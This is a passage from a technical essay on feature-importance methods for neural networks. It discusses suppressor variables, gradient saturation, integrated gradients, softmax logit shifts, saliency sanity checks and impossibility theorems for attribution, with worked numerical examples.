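To interpret parts in deeper layers, we have to work through all the layers before them. Bushnaq and colleagues use gradient attributions to link the parts of their language model into graphs. They therefore use gradient estimates to trace how parts affect one another, although the stochastic method dropped such estimates for scoring parts.

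Melander and colleagues use gradients for this step too, multiplying the gradient that passes through a mode's channels by the pixel values to produce a map. In an image of a violin, for example, one mode responds to shiny wood and another to hands. These maps have the usual weakness that a black pixel always scores zero.

For a bilinear layer that reads the input directly, the input gradient is $2Qx$, so the AGOP is

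$$A = 4\,Q\,S\,Q,$$

where $S$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the data. The diagonal of $A$ ranks the input features.

We can't recover $Q$ from $A$. If two inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, $A$ is the identity matrix for both $x_1x_2$ and $\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$, although $Q$ differs. The inputs interact in the first function but contribute separately in the second, and no score computed from $A$ alone can detect this difference.

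## Important weights on uninformative features

A layer's largest weights can belong to features that have no relationship with the target. This can happen even when the layer has none of the problems described so far, so that its factors are unique, its first-layer weights agree with its input gradients, and training has converged.

### A feature that only cancels noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first picks up a signal of interest mixed with interference, such as a heartbeat. The second picks up only the interference. Let $z$ be the signal, which is also the target, and let $d$ be the interference. If the two are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, the inputs are

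$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The best predictor is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which equals $z$ exactly. Here $x_2$ is a suppressor variable, which helps only by cancelling the noise in $x_1$.

| Inputs available | Smallest mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 |
| $x_1$ only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 |

So $x_2$ is useless alone but removes all the remaining error once $x_1$ is available. In the first section's terms, it has conditional but not marginal statistical importance.

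The AGOP of $x_1 - x_2$, an example from an earlier section, gives the two inputs equal importance. The first-layer weights of a linear network with balanced layers do too, because the network has only one output. Garson's and Olden's scores also tie when the network has a single linear hidden unit.

A suppressor can get the larger weight. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues use two classes whose averages differ in the first channel but not in the second. The noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best linear classifier gives them weights proportional to 1 and 2. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second, and 0.92 for the classifier's output. The second channel, the suppressor, has a positive weight here, so we can't recognise suppressors by looking for negative weights.

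Suppressors also arise when features are measured at different times. To detect a response to a stimulus, a classifier may subtract the activity before the stimulus from the activity after it. The earlier activity then gets a large weight, even though the brain could not yet have responded to the stimulus.

### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into a pattern, which describes how strongly the model's output is present in each feature. They write the inputs as

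$$x = a f + \varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is the pattern and $\varepsilon$ is everything in the inputs that is uncorrelated with $f$. Multiplying both sides by $f$ and averaging gives $\mathrm{Cov}(x, f) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$. For a linear model $f = w^\top x$ whose inputs have covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$, the left-hand side is $\Sigma_x w$, so

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

In the example, $x_1$ has variance 2, $x_2$ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The output has variance 1, so

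$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pattern shows that the signal is in $x_1$ and not in $x_2$. It is proportional to the weights if the features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, which is rare in brain recordings. The method is now standard for analysing such recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for instance, applies it because a decoder may give weight to brain areas with no relevant signal to cancel correlated noise.

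However, a pattern may contain very little information about the model. For a linear model fitted by least squares, Haufe and colleagues note that $\Sigma_x w$ equals the covariance of each feature with the target. Anyone could calculate these covariances from the data without fitting a model.

A pattern can also give credit to features the model doesn't use. Suppose we record a third feature, $x_3 = z$, but the model is still $f = x_1 - x_2$. The pattern is then $(1, 0, 1)$, although changing $x_3$ has no effect on the output. The body mass index in the first section got credit in the same way.

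Finally, covariance measures only linear relationships. If $x_1$ is symmetric around zero and $f = |x_1|$, the covariance and the pattern are both zero, even though the output depends only on $x_1$.

### Which scores give credit to the suppressor

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores that common methods give to a suppressor in a two-class problem. The table shows the results of applying the same methods to $f = x_1 - x_2$. "Typical" means the root mean square over the data.

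| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight or input gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Rise in error after setting the weight to zero | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in error after shuffling the feature | 4 | 2 |
| Typical Shapley value, correlations broken | 1.41 | 1 |
| Typical Shapley value, correlations kept | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |
| Spread of the average output given the feature | 0.71 | 0 |

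The last row shows FIRM, a score that measures how much the average output varies with a feature's value when only that feature is known. $x_2$ alone gives no information about $z$.

More surprisingly, the Shapley value that keeps correlations gives credit to $x_2$, even though Chen and colleagues recommended this version for learning about the world instead of the model. It does so because the calculation averages over both orders of the two features, and $x_2$ is very useful when it comes after $x_1$.

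(Two of the printed formulas appear to contain slips. The one for patterns leaves out the variance of the signal, and the one for integrated gradients contains squares that a linear model can't produce. Correcting them doesn't change which methods give credit to the suppressor.)

The table also includes the removal tests. Wilming and colleagues therefore argue that removing features doesn't establish that an importance score is correct, although many researchers treat it as the gold standard for checking these scores.

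In an earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested this on data with a known ground truth. They generated artificial images by adding together a pattern that depended on the class, a distractor pattern that did not, and correlated noise. They then trained linear classifiers on the images and checked whether each importance method highlighted only the pixels related to the class. Most of the methods failed to distinguish those pixels from suppressors. XAI-TRIS, a later set of benchmarks cited in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), extends this kind of test to nonlinear image problems.

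### The network does use the suppressor

One reply is that these scores accurately describe the model. Increasing $x_2$ by 1 lowers the output by 1, so a score of zero for $x_2$ would be unfaithful.

In a medical example from the 2021 benchmark paper, a blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, while the disease is equally common in both. Suppose the normal level is 5 in men and 3 in women, and the disease adds 2. A reading of 5 then means a healthy man or a sick woman, so an accurate model needs the patient's sex as an input. If a clerk enters the wrong sex, the diagnosis can be wrong, so someone checking the model should know that it uses sex. But a clinician who sees that sex has a large weight may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

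Both Wilming papers accept that a model can depend on a feature unrelated to the target. They still propose calling a feature important only if it is related to the target, because people tend to assume this when they read that a feature is important. They may be right about how people read these scores, but the definition has a serious problem with interactions. For example, neither of the two coins in the first section would count as important. The 2023 paper acknowledges that nonlinear problems need further work.

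So the suppressor example is a strong objection to reading weights as associations in the data, but not to reading them as a description of the network. Even when we use the weights to describe the data, a large weight on $x_2$ is wrong only if we take it to mean that $x_2$ is marginally important.

It is less clear how often suppressors get large weights in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, added artificial signals to real recordings from 38 electrodes in one resting patient's brain. They varied the signal's strength and the number of electrodes that received it, then trained two kinds of linear classifier. Electrodes without a signal rarely ranked among the top ten, and false positives appeared only when the signal was weak. With a support vector machine, the cosine similarity between the weights and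 the true signal was 0.66 for single time points and 0.84 when they averaged over each electrode.

This somewhat reassuring result may not carry over to other models. If $x_1 = kz + d$, the best predictor is $(x_1 - x_2)/k$, so the two weights remain equal in size however strong the signal is. A support vector machine behaves differently because its training penalises large weights. When the signal is strong enough to separate the conditions, cancelling the noise brings less benefit. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda also caution that knowing which of their simulated cases a real problem resembles is not easy.

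### Saturation

Gradients can also miss features that the network clearly uses. A function is saturated where it is nearly flat, and its gradient there is close to zero however much it changes elsewhere. Consider

$$f(x) = \max(0, x - 0.5) - \max(0, x - 1.5),$$

which is 0 below 0.5, rises steadily, and stays at 1 above 1.5. If $x$ is always either 0 or 2 in the data, the gradient is zero on every example, and so is the AGOP. Yet the output depends entirely on $x$. The two first-layer weights are both 1, so in this case the weights are a better guide than the gradients.

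Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found saturation throughout a large image classifier. They took 30 random photographs and brightened each one gradually from black to full brightness. The score for the top class always levelled off, for most images at about a fifth of full brightness. The scores before the final softmax levelled off too, so the softmax wasn't the only cause.

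For a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the classifier's score for "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the prediction didn't need those pixels.

Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

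$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt.$$

In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores of all the features add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

On 150 images, blacking out the 5,000 pixels with the highest integrated gradients lowered the classifier's score more than blacking out the 5,000 with the largest ordinary gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that blacking out pixels produces unnatural images, which may partly explain the drop in score.

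They also suggest that the gradients of important features are large early in training and become small only after the network has learned those features well. If so, a record kept during training, like those of Chan and colleagues, could identify important features whose gradients are small in the finished network. Sundararajan and colleagues did not test this idea.

### Adding the same function to every class score

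Classifiers have a further ambiguity. A network with several classes usually computes a raw score, or logit, $s_k$ for each class and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla g$ but leaves all the probabilities the same, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels in the softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that we can therefore change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without affecting any prediction.

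Take two classes with logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$, and add $10x_2$ to both:

| | Original logits | With $10x_2$ added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the first logit | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |
| Gradient of the second logit | (−1, 0) | (−1, 10) |
| AGOP diagonal, summed over logits | (2, 0) | (2, 200) |
| Probability of the first class at $x_1 = 1$ | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the second network, $x_2$ appears 100 times as important as $x_1$ according to the AGOP, but $x_2$ has no effect on the probabilities.

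This isn't a reparametrisation in the sense used so far, because the logits are different functions. It matters only if we care about the probabilities but measure the logits. We can avoid the problem by subtracting the average logit from each logit before computing gradients, which restores $(2, 0)$ in the example.

Using the gradients of the probabilities would also work but make saturation worse. With two classes, the gradient of $p_1$ is $p_1(1-p_1)$ times the gradient of $s_1 - s_2$. When $p_1$ is 0.9938, this factor is only 0.006.

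Ordinary training doesn't encourage large shared functions. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradients for the classes' output weights sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of those weights. Weight decay shrinks the average towards zero, so any shared function that passes through these weights fades if training continues long enough. Without weight decay, the average keeps its random starting value, and the shared function can still grow as the hidden units change.

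Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients often look meaningful when they could be arbitrary. They suggest that the logits implicitly model how likely an image is given its class, so their gradients reflect the structure of the data. If they are right, a gradient map that resembles an object is weak evidence that the classifier uses the highlighted parts to tell that object from others.

### Averages that hide a few inputs

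The AGOP averages squared gradients over the data, so a feature that matters a lot for a few inputs can have a low score. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, replace the single average with a curve. For each feature $j$ and each number $\alpha \ge 1$, they compute

$$m_j(\alpha) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x_n)\right|^\alpha\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

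At $\alpha = 1$ this is the average size of the gradient, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is the square root of the feature's diagonal entry in the AGOP. As $\alpha$ grows, the largest gradients count for more, and the limit is the largest gradient in the data.

Suppose one feature has a gradient of 1 on every input, while another has a gradient of 10 on 1% of the inputs and 0 on the rest:

| $\alpha$ | Steady feature | Occasional feature |
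|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.2 |
| ∞ | 1 | 10 |

The order of the two features depends on $\alpha$. A flat curve means the feature has a constant effect, and a rising curve means its effect varies. As Pizarroso and colleagues acknowledge, the curve can't show whether the variation comes from the feature itself or from an interaction with another feature.

They tested the curves on a function whose derivatives they knew:

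$$y = x_1^2 + 2x_2 + 0.1\sqrt[3]{x_3}.$$

The dataset had 50,000 examples with normally distributed inputs, plus several further inputs that had no effect on the output. Shapley values and permutation importance gave $x_3$ very little importance, but the curve for $x_3$ rose steeply and ended far above the other two. Pizarroso and colleagues count this as a success because the output changes fastest when $x_3$ is close to zero.

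This example is better evidence of a weakness. The term with $x_3$ contributes only about 0.13% of the variance of $y$. Its derivative is very large near zero, but only over a tiny range. Moving $x_3$ from −0.1 to 0.1 changes the output by 0.09, whereas moving $x_2$ by the same amount changes it by 0.4. Only for moves within about 0.011 of zero does $x_3$ have the larger effect, and fewer than 1% of the examples are in that range. The top of the curve depends on how close the nearest example happens to be to zero, so it would keep rising as we added data. This is the same problem as the fast, shallow ripple that dominated the AGOP in an earlier example. (The theorem behind the curves assumes a smooth function, which the cube root isn't at zero.)

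Pizarroso and colleagues also trained a small network to predict house prices in California. The average gradients and the curves ranked location as most important. Shapley values ranked the number of bedrooms first, and permutation importance was negative for location, meaning that the network became more accurate when they shuffled the location values. They prefer the curves' ranking because a map shows that prices depend strongly on location. But they say that the curves describe the model, not the data it learned from. A map of prices can't show what this network uses, and the negative permutation scores suggest that it may use location badly.

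In a second real dataset, on Parkinson's disease progression, the patient's sex had the largest average gradient. Sex takes only two values in these data, so its gradient describes changes to values that no patient has, like the gradients at 0 and 2 in the saturation example. Switching the recorded sex and comparing the two predictions would directly measure how much the prediction depends on sex.

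### Randomising the network

A score that describes a trained network should change if we destroy what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compares the importance maps before and after. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

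Plain gradient maps changed in these tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, hardly changed when the upper layers were randomised. They still showed sharp outlines of the object, much as an edge detector would, so they could not have reflected how the network classified it.

In the first test, the lengths of the first-layer weights don't change until the randomisation reaches the first layer, even though the network has already lost its ability to classify. The AGOP does change before then, because it depends on every layer. A training record doesn't change either, but this is reasonable for a measure of training importance.

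Scores that multiply the gradient by the input can seem stable across networks simply because they are zero wherever the input is zero. Suppose an image has 150 white pixels, with value 1, and 634 black ones, with value 0, and two unrelated networks have independent, normally distributed gradients at every pixel. The absolute values of their scores still have a correlation of about 0.59, because both networks' scores are zero at the black pixels.

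Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images may explain some of the results. If the object is always the only thing in the picture, maps for two very different networks can look alike because there is nothing else to highlight. Using tasks they designed, they found that some of the original conclusions may depend on the choice of task. This makes a failed test harder to interpret, but first-layer weights fail regardless, because of how they are defined.

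Passing a weight randomisation test is weak evidence that a score measures importance. For example, a score equal to the last digit of a pixel's first weight would change completely if that weight were randomised, but it would not measure importance.

### Impossibility results

Integrated gradients avoid the saturation problem by measuring the change from a baseline, but this has a cost. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that scores of this kind can be no better than guessing for some questions about a model. Their result needs several conditions:

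- The method is complete, so the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline (or its average over several baselines).
- The method is linear, so the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores for each model.
- The class of possible models is rich enough for a model's behaviour near the input to differ from its behaviour farther away. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this.
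- The user answers the question from the scores alone.

Integrated gradients and the usual Shapley values are complete and linear. People often ask whether changing a feature slightly would change the output.

Models with one input are enough to see the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \min(2x, 1).$$

Both functions rise from 0 to 1, so completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in each. But lowering the input to 0.9 changes the output of $f_A$ and not that of $f_B$. A user who sees only the score can't tell the two models apart, so they must answer "the output will change" with the same probability $q$ for both. They are then right about $f_A$ with probability $q$ and about $f_B$ with probability $1-q$. These probabilities are the sensitivity and the specificity, and they add up to 1, so the user does no better than by tossing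 a coin.

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. At the input, it is 1 for $f_A$ and 0 for $f_B$, which is the correct answer to the question. But the zero gradient would wrongly suggest that $f_B$ doesn't depend on its input at all, even though lowering the input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Each method gives the right answer to only one of these two questions.

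The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that no guarantee can hold for every model in a rich class, but the scores may still be informative about the networks that training usually produces. For example, the removal tests of Sundararajan and colleagues are evidence that integrated gradients contain useful information about one real classifier. The two networks in the section on connection weights, which have identical weights but different activation functions, show a similar limit on scores computed only from weights.

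Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model on inputs changed accordingly. Evaluating $f_A$ and $f_B$ at 0.9 and 1 shows the effect of a small change to the feature, and also evaluating them at 0 shows the effect of removing it.
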